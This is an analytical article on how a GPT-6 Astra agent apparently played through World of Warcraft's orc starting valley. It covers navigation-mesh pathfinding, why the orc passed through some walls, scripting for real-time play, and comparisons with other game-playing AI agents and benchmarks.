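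The agent needed the object updates described earlier to find out whether a particular boar was alive. It also needed live messages to see what a dead creature had dropped, how many kills the server had counted, and whether a peon was asleep (sleep is an aura). The running server stores some of this information. For instance, TrinityCore's *creature_respawn* table records when dead creatures are due to return, but it is in the character database, which is separate from the one that holds the quest data.

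A plan made from the files therefore had to allow for changes. If another creature attacked on the way to the scorpids, the orc had to deal with it first. If the nearest spawn point was empty, the script had to choose another or wait. On a busy server, other players might already have killed half the boars. No account mentions other players on this server, and if there were none, the files would have been a better guide than usual.

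AzerothCore's source code, if the agent consulted it, would have shown rules that the tables only partly show, such as exactly how the server combines the prerequisite fields. The `ScriptName` column in `creature` also refers to code that controls unusual creatures. The tables and the quest text should have been enough for this zone.

### The decisions in the developer's account

The developer describes several sensible decisions by the agent. They aren't equally good evidence of planning.

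Following the quest chains in order is the weakest evidence of planning from the files. The database lists the prerequisites, but the server also enforces them. Zureetha doesn't offer the medallion quest until the orc has dealt with the familiars, so an agent that had never opened the SQL files would also have done the chains in order. The files did save Astra from searching for the next quest giver.

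Taking both cave quests at once is more interesting, and it's the decision the files support best. The pick and the medallion are both in the cave, so a planner that compared their positions would group the two quests. Astra also had to finish Lazy Peons before going in, because otherwise Thazz'ril wouldn't have offered the second quest. This takes a little planning ahead. The gaming site Ten Ton Hammer recommends doing Lazy Peons early so that the player only has to go through the cave once.

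The visit to the trainer before the cave depends more on general knowledge. AzerothCore's *The `trainer_spell` table* gives the level and the price in copper coins for each ability, so the agent could see what its orc could learn and afford. The table contains nothing about when to go, so the agent had to understand that new abilities make fights easier and that the cave would be the hardest part of the zone. It could have inferred the difficulty from the creatures' levels, or from Zureetha's warning in the quest text that the medallion's owner may be stronger than the familiars. The trainer was also close to the quest givers, so the visit took little time. Warcraft Wiki's guide also has the player sell junk and then train before entering the cave.

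Selling junk is similar. AzerothCore's `item_template` gives each item a quality level and a selling price, so junk is easy to recognise. It is worth selling because bags fill up and training costs money, but the agent had to connect those facts itself or remember them from other games.

At this level, equipping upgrades requires the least game knowledge. A weapon's row gives its minimum and maximum damage and the time between swings. A weapon that does 3 to 5 damage every 2 seconds averages 2 damage per second, and one that does 5 to 9 every 2.8 seconds averages 2.5, so the slower one is better. Armour is even simpler to compare. It is harder to know which items the character can use. For example, according to WoWWiki's *Quest:Vile Familiars (Warlock 2)*, one reward for that warlock quest is a staff that new warlocks haven't learned to use.

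Several quests in the valley also make the player choose one reward from a short list. Cutting Teeth offers gloves or boots, and Vile Familiars offers a club, a hand blade, a hatchet or a walking stick. The agent must have made these choices, but the accounts don't report what it picked. The item rows contain enough information to choose well, and a list of the rewards the agent took would show whether it used that information.

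## Finding a route, and walking through walls

The database gave the agent the coordinates of every quest giver and spawn point, but an orc that runs straight towards a set of coordinates will often hit something. The cave in the north of the valley has several passages, so the direction to a target inside it may be quite different from the direction the orc has to walk. Height also matters, because a spot on the cave floor can have the same x and y as a spot on the hill above it.

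*Chapter 20*, part of a tutorial on writing a World of Warcraft bot, compares route-finding to a common programming interview exercise, in which the candidate must find the shortest path across a grid with some cells blocked. In the game, the obstacles are trees and buildings.

Agent-wow's developer wrote that pathfinding is "always one of the main challenges" for "heuristics-based bots", which follow rules a programmer wrote in advance. The programmer can record a walk by hand and have the bot replay it, but this fails when a fight pulls the character off the recorded path. Another common rule is to run straight at the target and jump or sidestep whenever the character stops making progress. This can get the character around a tree, but it fails badly in a cave. A bot that must be able to reach any location needs a map of the walkable ground.

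### How the mesh is made

A navigation mesh covers the walkable ground with convex polygons. The straight line between any two points in a convex polygon stays inside it, so a character can walk directly from one to the other without hitting a wall. A route finder only has to work out which polygons to cross and in what order.

The game client doesn't include such a mesh, so private-server projects generate one from the terrain and buildings in the client's files. Firelands Project's *VMap Pipeline*, which documents a server for a later version of the game, describes four tools that run in order. The first extracts the terrain, the second extracts the buildings, and the third assembles the buildings into collision files called vmaps. The fourth generates the mesh, though Firelands had not started on that one. AzerothCore's *MMAP Namespace Reference* lists separate components for handling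 terrain, generating single tiles and generating whole maps.

The terrain is fairly coarse, with height points about 4.2 yards apart. TrinityCore divides each map into squares 533⅓ yards wide and each square into 128 steps per side. Caves and mines are separate models, and the terrain has holes where they fit into a hillside.

Recast, Detour's companion library, turns all this geometry into polygons. It divides the space into narrow columns, typically about a quarter of a yard wide, and finds the solid surfaces in each. It keeps a surface if the slope is gentle enough, there is room overhead for a character, and the character could step onto it from a neighbouring column. Then it trims a margin along the walls, because the width of a character's body keeps its centre from reaching them. Finally, it joins the remaining columns into regions, traces their outlines and cuts them into convex polygons.

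TrinityCore's generator does this separately for each tile, working on several in parallel, and writes each to its own file. Tile numbers increase southwards and eastwards, with the centre of the map at 32. The boar from the earlier example, at x = −600 and y = −4300, has tile coordinates 32 + 600/533.3 = 33.1 and 32 + 4300/533.3 = 40.1. The valley's continent is map 1, so the file for the boar's tile is `0013340.mmtile`.

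The result is a simplified copy of the world. If a wall is missing from the terrain and building files, Recast covers the spot with ordinary floor.

### A route across five polygons

To find a route, Detour looks up the polygons nearest to the start and the destination, searches for a chain of polygons that connects them, and straightens the path through that chain.

The search uses an algorithm called A* (pronounced "A star"). For each polygon that it reaches, A* calculates

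f = g + h

where g is the length of the path so far and h is the straight-line distance from there to the goal. It then continues from the polygon with the lowest f. Detour measures g through the midpoints of the edges that neighbouring polygons share. Docs.rs' *nav_mesh_query.rs*, a version of Detour's search code in the programming language Rust, limits a search to 4,096 nodes. A route across a continent might need more than that, but a starting valley shouldn't.

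Suppose a large rock stands between the orc and a quest giver. In this invented example, coordinates give yards east, then yards north. The rock extends from −5 to 8 east and from 12 to 32 north.

```
+-----------------------------------+
|   E               goal (0, 44)    |
+-----------------+-----------+-----+
|                 |           |  D  |
|   B             |   rock    +-----+
|                 |           |  C  |
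+-----------------+-----------+-----+
|   A               start (0, 0)    |
+-----------------------------------+
```

The western passage (B) is 22 yards wide, and the eastern one (C and D) is 2 yards wide. The sketch isn't to scale.

| Polygon | Entry point | g | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 0 | 44 | 44 |
| B | (−16, 12) | 20 | 35.8 | 55.8 |
| C | (9, 12) | 15 | 33.2 | 48.2 |
| D | (9, 22) | 25 | 23.8 | 48.8 |
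| E | (9, 32) | 35 | 15 | 50 |

The search reaches B and C from A. C has the lower f, so the search continues from there to D and then to E, which contains the goal. E has an f of 50 and B has 55.8, so the search stops without going through the western passage.

The chain is A, C, D, E. A path through the midpoints would swing unnecessarily out to the middle of the eastern passage, so Detour pulls the path tight, like a string, against the corners of the rock. The final waypoints are (0, 0), (8, 12), (8, 32) and (0, 44), and the path is 48.8 yards long.

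### What the agent wrote

According to Tom's Hardware, the agent's C++ helper takes a start and a destination and returns the waypoints as coordinates, or an error if there is no complete path. 克雷西 adds that the helper outputs JSON, a text format for structured data, and that the agent's Python walking code reads this output.

Most of the difficult work already existed:

| Part | Made by |
|---|---|
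| Terrain, buildings and caves | Blizzard |
| Tools that extract them and generate the mesh | Private-server developers |
| Recast and Detour | Mikko Mononen and other open-source contributors |
| C++ helper | GPT-6 Astra |
| Python code that walks the route | GPT-6 Astra |

AzerothCore uses the mesh files to move its own creatures, and they weren't made specially for the agent either. A boar chasing the orc and the orc running to the cave may both have been following routes from the same mesh.

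Other people had written similar helpers. Jnnshschl's *AmeisenNavigation* (2018) is a C++ program that finds routes for a World of Warcraft bot, using TrinityCore's mesh files with Recast and Detour. The simulated players in *AzerothGhost* also use mmaps to find routes. AmeisenNavigation runs as a server that a bot contacts over a network connection, whereas 克雷西 describes the agent's helper as a program that the Python code calls. If the helper restarts for each route, it has to reload the mesh, but a small valley needs only a few tiles.

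A model trained on projects like these would have learned which parts to combine, but it still had to get several details right. Height is the second coordinate in Detour and the third in the game, so the helper has to reorder the coordinates of every position it sends to Detour or gets back. Each tile file also starts with a short header, added by the server projects, that the helper has to skip before passing the rest to Detour.

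When Detour can't reach the destination, it normally returns a path to the nearest polygon it can reach and marks the result as partial. For a target inside the cave, that polygon might be on the hillside directly above, and a program that ignored the mark would walk the orc there. The agent's helper reports an error instead, so the model can try something else.

The Python code then has to turn a few waypoints into a series of position reports. At 7 yards per second, the route around the rock takes about 7 seconds. An ordinary client reports its position roughly twice a second while running, so the route would take about 14 reports. The waypoints give the height of the ground only at the corners, so on long straight stretches the code should also look up the height between them, or the orc will sink into any rise in the ground. None of the accounts describes how the agent handled this.

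### Why the walls didn't stop the orc

The developer suggested that the few walls the orc went through possibly lacked collision properties. There are several ways this could happen.

An ordinary client has the geometry of walls on disk and stops the character when the player runs into one. But agent-wow came without movement code, so unless the agent wrote its own collision check, which no account mentions, the navigation mesh was the only thing on the client side that kept the orc out of walls.

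The server could have been a second barrier. AzerothCore's *WorldSession Class Reference* includes the code that handles a movement message, and its checks are these:

- The server ignores the message if it is for a different character, or if the character is in the middle of a teleport.
- It rejects impossible coordinates, and it rejects movement by a character that something has rooted to the spot.
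- It calls any anti-cheat code that the server's owner has installed, which can disconnect the player.
- If the new position is below the bottom of the map, it kills the character.

None of these checks compares the position with walls or the mesh. The code rejects a position more than 533 yards from the character's last one, but only if the character is on a ship, zeppelin or other transport. Anti-cheat code could add stricter tests, but there would be little reason to install it on a private server built for an AI agent.

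The server's vmaps record where many of the walls are. The server uses them to decide, for instance, whether a wall blocks a spell, but not to stop a player from walking through one. Other games check movement more closely. Unreal Engine's *UCharacterMovementComponent::ServerCheckClientError* documents a function that compares the client's position with the server's and decides whether the difference is large enough to need a correction.

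So the orc could probably have run to the cave in a straight line, through the hills. The agent built a route finder anyway. It may not have known how little the server checks, or it may have set out to walk like a normal player. Staying on the mesh also helps in combat, because a creature that can't find a path to its target may stop fighting and return to its spawn point.

The orc went through only a few walls, most likely because the mesh had floor where those walls should have been. The server's tolerance can't explain why only those walls were affected, since it applies to every wall in the game. 克雷西 states the mesh explanation outright, although the developer's own explanation, as Tom's Hardware reports it, is more tentative. The two explanations are consistent, because the generator builds the mesh from collision data and a wall with no collision data would not appear in it.

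It is still unclear where the wall went missing, and there are at least three possibilities. Blizzard may have left collision off the wall, as it does with some decorations, such as bushes and banners, that any player can walk through. The extraction tools may have lost a wall that works in the ordinary client. Or the server may add the wall while the world is running, in which case it wouldn't be in the files used to generate the mesh. Simplification errors are a less likely cause, because they usually move an outline by half a yard or so and don't remove a whole wall.

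Private-server developers know this data has faults. In *Extractor & Maps, VMaps, MMaps*, a GitHub discussion of TrinityCore's extraction tools, one participant notes that the mesh generator's code already contains some manual changes, and another links to a video of a tool for fixing vmaps by hand.

Another possible explanation for the same facts is that the helper returned an error at a few spots, and the agent stopped using the mesh there and sent the orc in a straight line. The accounts don't mention this or rule it out. Someone could check by taking the positions from the video and requesting a route from the helper between the two sides of each wall. A direct line through the wall would confirm that the mesh was at fault. Walking into the same wall with an ordinary 3.3.5a client would then show whether human players can get through it too.

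The developer said the agent could "exploit map bugs", and *GPT-6 Astra прошел стартовую зону World of Warcraft* describes the agent as discovering the faulty areas and using them. Both descriptions suggest that the model noticed the errors in the map. It may have, but it didn't need to notice them to walk through a wall. If the rock in the example were missing from the mesh, the floor between the orc and the quest giver would be open, and Detour would return the straight 44-yard line. Detour looks for short routes, so it will go through a missing wall whenever that makes the route shorter. The agent had no picture showing the wall, so the route would have looked like any other.

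克雷西 disagrees with the developer's wording and says that Astra neither knew nor cared that it was a bug. That is plausible, but only the logs could confirm it. If the model tested walls for gaps, or chose a route because it went through one, "exploit" would be the right word. Whether that would also be cheating depends on what the agent was allowed to do.

### Were the routes optimal?

The developer called the agent's pathfinding abilities "optimal". That is too strong if taken literally, even when judging the routes only by distance, but it is fair enough as a compliment, since the orc evidently got everywhere it needed to go.

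In the example, Detour chose the eastern passage because the route through its midpoints was 50 yards long, against 60 for the western one. But the western passage is wide, so its midpoints are far from the rock, whereas a character would cut close to the corner. Once straightened, the western route is 13 + 20 + 13 = 46 yards, almost 3 yards shorter than the route Detour returned. Detour straightens the path only after choosing the polygons, so it had already discarded the shorter route. Other algorithms do guarantee the shortest path across a mesh.

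In practice this hardly matters, because the orc would lose only 0.4 seconds. A player who knows the valley might save more time than that by jumping off a ledge, which the mesh doesn't allow unless somebody has added a link for it.

The mesh contains no creatures, so Detour will send a level 2 orc through the middle of a camp if that is the shortest way across. Detour also lets a program give some kinds of ground more weight, which could help. If the helper counted the eastern passage double because enemies were standing in it, that route would total 15 + 20 + 20 + 15 = 70, and the search would choose the western passage at 60. To do this, the agent would have had to combine the mesh with creature positions from the SQL files or the live messages, and the coverage gives no sign that it did. A simpler way to avoid enemies would have been to choose an intermediate destination and request two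 separate routes.

Detour also finds only one route at a time, so it can't prevent an unnecessary second trip to the cave, which would waste far more time than a wrong turn around the rock.

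## Playing in real time with a model that thinks slowly

An agent can spend a minute choosing a route while the orc stands somewhere safe. In a fight, most creatures in the valley attack about every two seconds, and a player can use an ability roughly every 1.5 seconds. The server keeps the fight going whether or not a new command arrives, and a large model may need many seconds to produce one.

### The Portal run

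GPT-6 Astra's run through Portal shows how slow the model can be. Portal is a 2007 single-player puzzle game in which the player gets around by placing linked doorways on walls and floors. An AI enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had the model play it in September 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, the game stayed paused while the model studied a screenshot and the player's position and wrote a sequence of inputs. A modified tool then unpaused the game and carried out the inputs.

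Each sequence could have up to 1,000 steps and cover about 99 seconds of play, according to *Incredible! A foreign developer had GPT-6 Astra play Portal on its own* (Rocky, 2026). The model couldn't react to anything that happened partway through, so long sequences were risky. It seems to have mostly used short ones, since tbreak puts the active play at roughly two hours, or about two seconds for each of the run's 3,336 tool calls (requests from the model to an outside program).

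The token counts below come from Hardwareluxx, a German technology site, and the averages follow from the totals.

| | Whole run | Average per tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 23 hours 43 minutes | 25.6 seconds |
| Time with the game running | About 2 hours | 2.2 seconds |
| Input tokens | 433.2 million | 130,000 |
| Output tokens | 1.6 million | 480 |
| Price through OpenAI's API | $571.18 | 17 cents |

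The model reread far more text than it wrote. About 426.4 million of the input tokens were cached, meaning that OpenAI had already processed them in an earlier request and charged less for them. At list prices of $10 per million new input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the new input would have cost about $68 and the output about $80. The cached input would have cost another $423, nearly three quarters of the total. CozyBlaze didn't pay these amounts because a $200-a-month subscription covered the run.

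At 25.6 seconds per call, the model could make 94 calls in 40 minutes. Finishing the valley would take more than that if each call performed one action. Accepting and handing in the 12 quests in the earlier table takes 24 actions. Killing eight boars, eight familiars, Sarkoth and Yarrog takes 18 fights. Each fight takes four actions (choosing a target, approaching it, attacking it and looting it), which adds 72. The total is 96, without counting the scorpids, the cactus apples, the peons or any walking between quests.

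The Portal figure is only a rough guide to the model's speed in the Warcraft run. CozyBlaze's Portal run used the highest reasoning effort, one step above the Warcraft setting, and the model had to process screenshots. Rocky also reports that a capacity shortage interrupted the session, which then continued in a faster mode. If each call in the Warcraft run took five seconds, the model could make 480 calls in 40 minutes. That might be enough to get through the quests one action at a time, but the model would miss about three chances to use an ability during each call.

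A single boar wouldn't be much of a problem even at 25.6 seconds per call, because the orc keeps swinging after one attack command. The boar from the earlier example, with 42 health, would die after five blows of 9 damage. But the command applies to only one target, so if a second boar joined in, the orc would kill the first and then stand there while the second hit it. A boar that swings every two seconds gets in 12 or 13 blows in 25.6 seconds.

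### A program for the fast part

The model can avoid this delay by writing a program that reads the server's messages and responds without calling the model each time. The following loop, which is an illustration and not the agent's own code, handles one fight. The labels on the right show which part of the system makes each decision.

```
fight(kind, retreat_health, safe_place):         MODEL sets these
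  target = nearest living creature of that kind  SCRIPT
  if there is no target: return "none found"     MODEL decides what next
  repeat every 0.2 seconds:
    read the new server messages
    if my health is 0: return "died"             MODEL decides what next
    if the target is dead:
      loot it                                    SCRIPT
      return "killed"                            MODEL decides what next
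    if my health is below retreat_health:
      run to safe_place                          SCRIPT
      return "retreated"                         MODEL decides what next
    if the target is out of reach:
      take the next step towards it              SCRIPT
    else:
      face it and attack                         SCRIPT
    if 60 seconds have passed: return "stuck"    MODEL decides what next
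```

This loop would run 128 times in the 25.6 seconds that an average Portal call took, and it uses no tokens while it runs. Even if the model could answer quickly enough to choose an action every 1.5 seconds, doing so for 40 minutes would take 1,600 calls and cost about $274 at the Portal run's average price per call.

The model makes the script's decisions in advance. When it writes "retreat below 30% health", it decides when to retreat in every later fight, and the script only has to compare two numbers. The model can then spend its time on questions that need more thought, such as which quest to do next or why the last three fights ended in a retreat. If it runs the script in the background, it can think about the next quest while the orc is still killing boars.

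With this division, the Portal pace would be fast enough. If each quest needed three model calls, 12 quests would take 36 calls, or about 15 minutes. That would leave 25 minutes even if the orc stood still during every call.

A model that thinks slowly can still play well in few actions. On the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, where the games are turn-based and wait for the player, ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline. Portal with a pause button is similar, but a live Warcraft server doesn't wait. The Warcraft run also depended on general access to the command line. CozyBlaze had disabled this for Portal, so the model could send the game a list of inputs but couldn't write a program to play it.

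### The division in the Warcraft run

The accounts establish that a script did at least some of the fast work, but they say much less about who made the decisions.

| Work | Probably done by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading messages and updating the record of the world | Script | Tom's Hardware and 克雷西 both report it |
| Sending commands to the server | Script | Tom's Hardware reports it |
| Walking along a route | Script | 克雷西 describes the Python code |
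| Choosing targets, fighting and looting | Script | Inferred from the timing |
| Choosing quests, training and equipment | Model | Inferred from the kind of decision |
| Finding and fixing faults in the script | Model | Inferred, since only the model was writing code |

*GPT-6 Astra прошел стартовую зону World of Warcraft* describes a different division of work, in which the script turned the messages into a description of the game and the model then sent the commands. This may be a loose summary, or the model may have started each action by running a short script that sent the message for it. In the second case, it would be true to say that either the script or the model sent the message.

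The timing suggests that the script could at least finish a fight without help from the model, because a model that chose every action itself would have had to work several times faster than in the Portal run. But the zone is easy and the orc attacks automatically, so the lack of deaths doesn't prove that the script had a retreat rule or any other emergency rule.

None of the coverage gives the number of times the model stepped in during the 40 minutes. These could be counted from the missing logs, and CozyBlaze did publish cleaned session logs for Portal. The video could also give a rough idea, since an orc that often stands still for 20 seconds between fights is probably waiting for the model. However, the developer may have cut these pauses, as CozyBlaze did in the Portal video.

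Either a low or a high number of interventions would be a good result, but they would show different skills. If the model stepped in five times, it had written something close to a complete bot for the valley, which depends more on programming ability. If it stepped in 200 times, it was playing the game itself and using the script more like a set of commands, which depends more on decisions during play.

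### Earlier agents that wrote code to play

The best-known early example of a language model playing a game this way is Voyager, a Minecraft agent that researchers from Nvidia and several universities introduced in 2023. It used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to write short JavaScript programs for tasks such as mining wood or fighting a zombie. If a program failed, GPT-4 tried again using the error message and the state of the game. Voyager saved working programs in a library so that later programs could call them.

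Voyager started with more help than agent-wow gave Astra. Its programs used Mineflayer, a library with functions for moving, digging and attacking, while Astra had to write its own functions. Voyager also paused the Minecraft server while GPT-4 was thinking, much as CozyBlaze later did with Portal, so the game ran only while Voyager's programs were carrying out a task.

RuneBench, a more recent project, uses another old online role-playing game, RuneScape. PlayGround.ru's *Проект RuneBench превратил сервер в полигон для нейросетей* reports that RuneBench's creator, Max Bittker, first had models look at the screen and click with a mouse. This failed because the models were slow and often misclicked. He then wrote a library that gives the model the state of the game as structured data and turns the model's decisions into network messages. The benchmark measures how quickly agents gain experience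 and complete chains of tasks in 30 minutes of game time.

RuneBench's history supports the approach in the Warcraft run, but it isn't a clean comparison between writing programs and choosing actions one at a time. Bittker replaced the pictures with data and replaced the mouse at the same time, and either change could have made most of the difference. A cleaner test would give one model the same server messages and basic commands in two conditions. The model would choose every command itself in the first and could write loops in the second.

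Choosing actions one at a time can work well when the actions are large enough. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes TITAN, an agent built to look for bugs in two commercial online role-playing games. TITAN's model receives a simplified description of the game, in which health is only high, medium or low, and usually picks from about five recommended actions. TITAN completed 95% of the test tasks, compared with 82% for the best of the other automated methods.

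TITAN's actions include "move to this location" and "attack this target", so something else has to handle the individual steps. Astra's setup would be similar if the model called its own functions one at a time, except that people designed TITAN's commands in advance. Wang and colleagues didn't compare the model with programs it had written itself. They criticise ordinary test scripts because people have to write them for each task and they often break when the game changes. That criticism applies less to a model that can rewrite its script within a minute or two of a failure.

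### What the script doesn't expect

A script handles only the situations its author thought of, and the loop above would have problems even in the valley. It picks the creature nearest in a straight line, which works for boars on open ground. In the cave, the nearest familiar might be on the other side of a wall, and the route to it might lead past four others. The loop would keep following its target while those four attacked the orc.

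The retreat rule is doubtful too. A creature with AzerothCore's default speed runs 8 yards per second and the orc runs 7, so the creature would catch up and keep hitting the orc from behind. If the boar has 3 health left, one more blow is much safer than retreating. A better rule would compare how long each side is likely to survive, and it would be easy to write once someone had noticed the problem.

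Other failures are less dangerous but could still stop the run. If the orc's bags are full, the loot command won't pick up a scorpid tail, and a script that doesn't check the bags could kill scorpids indefinitely without making progress. If a creature gives up the chase, the orc can't damage it until it has run home. Some quests also need a different function. The fight loop can't wake a peon, for example, because it succeeds only when the target is dead.

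The script has to detect a problem before the model can help. The 60-second limit in the example is there to catch problems that the author didn't foresee, without having to identify them. It would miss the scorpid problem, because each fight would end normally with "killed". To catch that, the script or the model would have to compare the number of kills with the quest's progress. PlayGround.ru reports that the weaker agents in RuneBench got stuck repeating the same mistake, while the successful ones quickly found a way around it.

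Returning control to the model is also risky in a live game. If the script stops in the middle of the cave, the orc may spend the next 20 seconds standing next to an enemy. It would be safer for the script to finish the fight or leave the area before reporting the problem.

Restarting a repaired script can also leave gaps in its record of nearby objects. The new script may start with an empty record, and most object updates contain only changes, so a boar ten yards away may be missing. If the agent's module still had enough old messages in memory, the new script could rebuild its record from them. Otherwise, the agent could log out and back in to make the server send everything again.

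## What 40 minutes and no deaths measures

None of the press accounts gives a human time to compare with the orc's 40 minutes. The proper comparison would be a timed run by a person doing every quest in the valley on a 3.3.5a server. The route reconstructed earlier allows a rough estimate of how long that would take.

| Part of the run | Assumption | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Running | 3,500 yards at 7 yards per second | 8 |
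| Fighting | 40 fights of 15 seconds, including looting | 10 |
| Everything else | Conversations, shopping, cactus apples and peons | 5 or more |

The distance is the sum of straight lines between map positions, so the real paths are somewhat longer. The 40 fights are the 18 named in the quests, about a dozen with scorpids, and about ten with creatures that get in the way. On these figures, a player who knew the valley and never hesitated would need about 25 minutes. Someone new to the game, who reads the quest texts and has to look for the cave, could easily take more than 40.

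Forty minutes is an ordinary time for playing through the zone. It is unclear from the accounts whether that time also included writing the message module and the route finder. If it did, the result would be much more impressive.

GamesRadar+'s *WoW Classic Hardcore world-first race is won by MMO gambler* reports that the streamer VitochieR1 took around 70 hours to become the first player to reach the maximum level on WoW Classic's Hardcore servers, where death is permanent. Astra's 40 minutes is about 1% of that time, though the two aren't directly comparable because Classic is a re-release of the original game, with a level cap of 60 instead of 80. Every Hardcore character that has left a starting zone also did so without dying.

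### Bots that already played without a picture

Like the orc's agent, the simulated players in *AzerothGhost* play without seeing the game, using the same protocol and the same kind of mesh files. Programmers wrote their behaviour by hand. According to *bot*, a simulated player makes a decision every 200 milliseconds by default, and its modes include "grind" and "dungeon". It can attack, cast spells, loot and walk. Version 1.0.8 lists no function for accepting a quest or handing one in, so the orc's agent covered more of the game in that respect.

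The same documentation gives an example of how the fast part of a bot can fail. The looting function used to pause for 700 milliseconds, which stopped the bot from making any other decisions, and in one test the bot sent 122 loot requests in about 45 seconds. A programmer had to notice this and rewrite the function. GPT-6 Astra probably made similar mistakes, but it could read the results and repair its own code.

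The bots in Playerbots, the ready-made add-on that agent-wow's developer left out, are closer to full players. One server setup on GitHub credits the add-on to liyunfan1223 and other contributors, who built on earlier work by ike3. The bots run inside the server program, so they don't need a picture or a network connection. StygianTheBest's *StygianCore Revived 2025* (2025), a packaged private server, starts with 500 of them by default, and The Lab lets a lone player summon a full party of bots.

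Playing World of Warcraft without a picture is therefore not new, and neither is levelling without a human. Glider, a commercial bot, levelled characters on Blizzard's own servers in the 2000s, until Blizzard and Glider's maker ended up in court. The AI-model projects that 克雷西 found on GitHub mostly worked from screenshots, which they processed with either image-recognition software or a language model.

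What's new is that a model built the player after a one-sentence request. Playerbots took several people's work, whereas here the human wrote the client and the prompt. Playerbots work all over the world map, but nobody has shown that the orc's script would keep working for even a day outside the valley without repairs. It probably wouldn't, though the model could repair it.

### What the absence of deaths is worth

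Blizzard made the valley for people in their first hour of the game, and fairly careless players survive it. Getting through 40 easy fights without dying rules out a really bad script, but it doesn't distinguish a decent one from an excellent one. A script with a 1% chance of dying in each fight would survive all 40 about 67% of the time, and one with a 5% chance would still survive about one time in eight.

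The score is also weak evidence of how well an agent handles hard fights. In the valley, the orc rarely has to interrupt a spell, keep an ally alive or deal with several strong enemies at once, so an agent that can't do any of these things could finish the zone with the same score.

A run with many deaths can still succeed. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents from Google DeepMind that played Minecraft, a game about gathering materials, building and surviving. The agents wrote programs and read text, much as the orc's agent did. Playing on Easy difficulty, they killed the Ender Dragon, the game's traditional ending, in 27 hours and 14 minutes. They died 605 times on the way, or about once every 11 minutes per agent.

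Some of those deaths were deliberate. At one point the dragon got stuck, and the agents had to leave its dimension so that the game would reset it. All four jumped into the void within six minutes, because dead players respawn at their beds, outside that dimension. Dying in World of Warcraft also carries little penalty, so an agent optimizing only for time might sometimes accept it. The absence of deaths is best read as a sign that no fight went badly wrong.

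### How much the harness contributes

On ARC-AGI-3, where the choice of harness changed the model's score so much, ARC Prize tried six levels of reasoning effort in each of the two harnesses. These are four of them:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high (the Warcraft setting) | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
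| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

(Fortune printed 66% for the best score in the standard harness. The table has ARC Prize's own figures.)

In the standard harness, the model can lose useful reasoning between requests. Suppose it reasons at length about why a door opened but notes only "blue switch opens door". When a second door stays shut, it has to work out again why the first one opened.

The harness, the software around the model, affects speed as well as success. On games the model solved in both harnesses, it was about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens when its reasoning was preserved. The same model could therefore take much more or less than 40 minutes in a different harness.

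Codex probably resembles the second harness, since it is OpenAI's own product and can also condense long conversations. The agent playing the orc could also use its code as memory. Once it had written a Python function to read movement messages, it could use the function without retaining the reasoning behind it.

ARC Prize also observed that Astra used a very dense shorthand for the games. One of its notes recorded the turn number, the player's position and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing, all in a single line. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, the model could also run code, and it built a set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and then wrote a script that checked its predictions against what happened.

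That is very close to what the agent did in the valley, and it happened in games whose rules nobody had given the model. This makes the Warcraft account easier to believe. ARC Prize adds that the PRO-LONG results measure the model and its tools combined, and that its human testers had no such tools. Comparing the Warcraft run with a human player's has the same limitation.

Ready-made tools can matter as much as memory. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* contrasts the Gemini team with an earlier project by AI Bengineering. In that project, a single agent running mostly on Claude Opus 5 killed the same dragon using the project's 37 high-level tools.

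| | Gemini team | Claude agent |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 4 | 1 |
| Difficulty | Easy | Normal |
| Tools supplied | A general library for Minecraft bots | 37 high-level tools |
| Time | 27 hours 14 minutes | 3 hours 56 minutes |
| Deaths | 605 | 1 |
| Estimated cost | $520 | $93 |

The models also differed, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the tools. But it would be odd to conclude from this table that Claude Opus 5 is seven times better at Minecraft. Agent-wow supplied less than either project did, since the Gemini team used Mineflayer, the library Voyager had relied on.

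### A game the model had read about

World of Warcraft came out in 2004, and the model's training data probably included many quest guides for the game and much of the documentation of its protocol. The article *GPT-6 Astra прошел стартовую зону World of Warcraft* describes the model's structured environment as unfamiliar. That description fits agent-wow's module system, which was new, but not the game.

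Faldor and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own run. They write that Gemini 4 Argon had extensive knowledge of Minecraft, so the run tests whether an agent can turn that knowledge into working programs and teamwork over a long task. It doesn't test whether the agent can play an unfamiliar game.

A model can know what to do and still fail to do it at the right time. Any guide to Minecraft explains that ten crystals on top of tall pillars heal the dragon, and that a player should destroy them first. The model behind the Gemini team had very likely read this thousands of times. Yet the team entered the dragon's dimension around hour 13 and fought until about hour 21 before one agent pointed out the crystals' importance to the others. The orc's agent may have been following old advice when it visited a trainer before the cave, but it followed that advice at the right moment.

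The valley didn't require Astra to learn an unfamiliar game, so ARC-AGI-3 is much better evidence of whether it can. ARC Prize tested around 500 members of the public, who weren't chosen for their skill at puzzles, and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With its reasoning preserved, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer on average, so it can evidently learn new games quickly.

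### One run and no comparison

The developer reported one run with one model, and the number of attempts is unknown. Faldor and colleagues also report only one run, but they state that it was their first launch, which rules out a long series of unpublished failures.

The lack of a second model for comparison is a bigger gap. OpenAI's own launch figures for OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer tasks, include one. Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The 40 minutes is meaningful there because the older model was slower and did worse. In the valley, GPT-5.6 Sol might have failed at the first message or finished in 45 minutes. If it had finished in 45 minutes, the run would show more about agent-wow and good documentation than about GPT-6 Astra.

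Running three or four models a few times each, on identical servers and with the same prompt, would settle this. The zone is short enough that a hobbyist could afford the runs.

### The same model in a longer game

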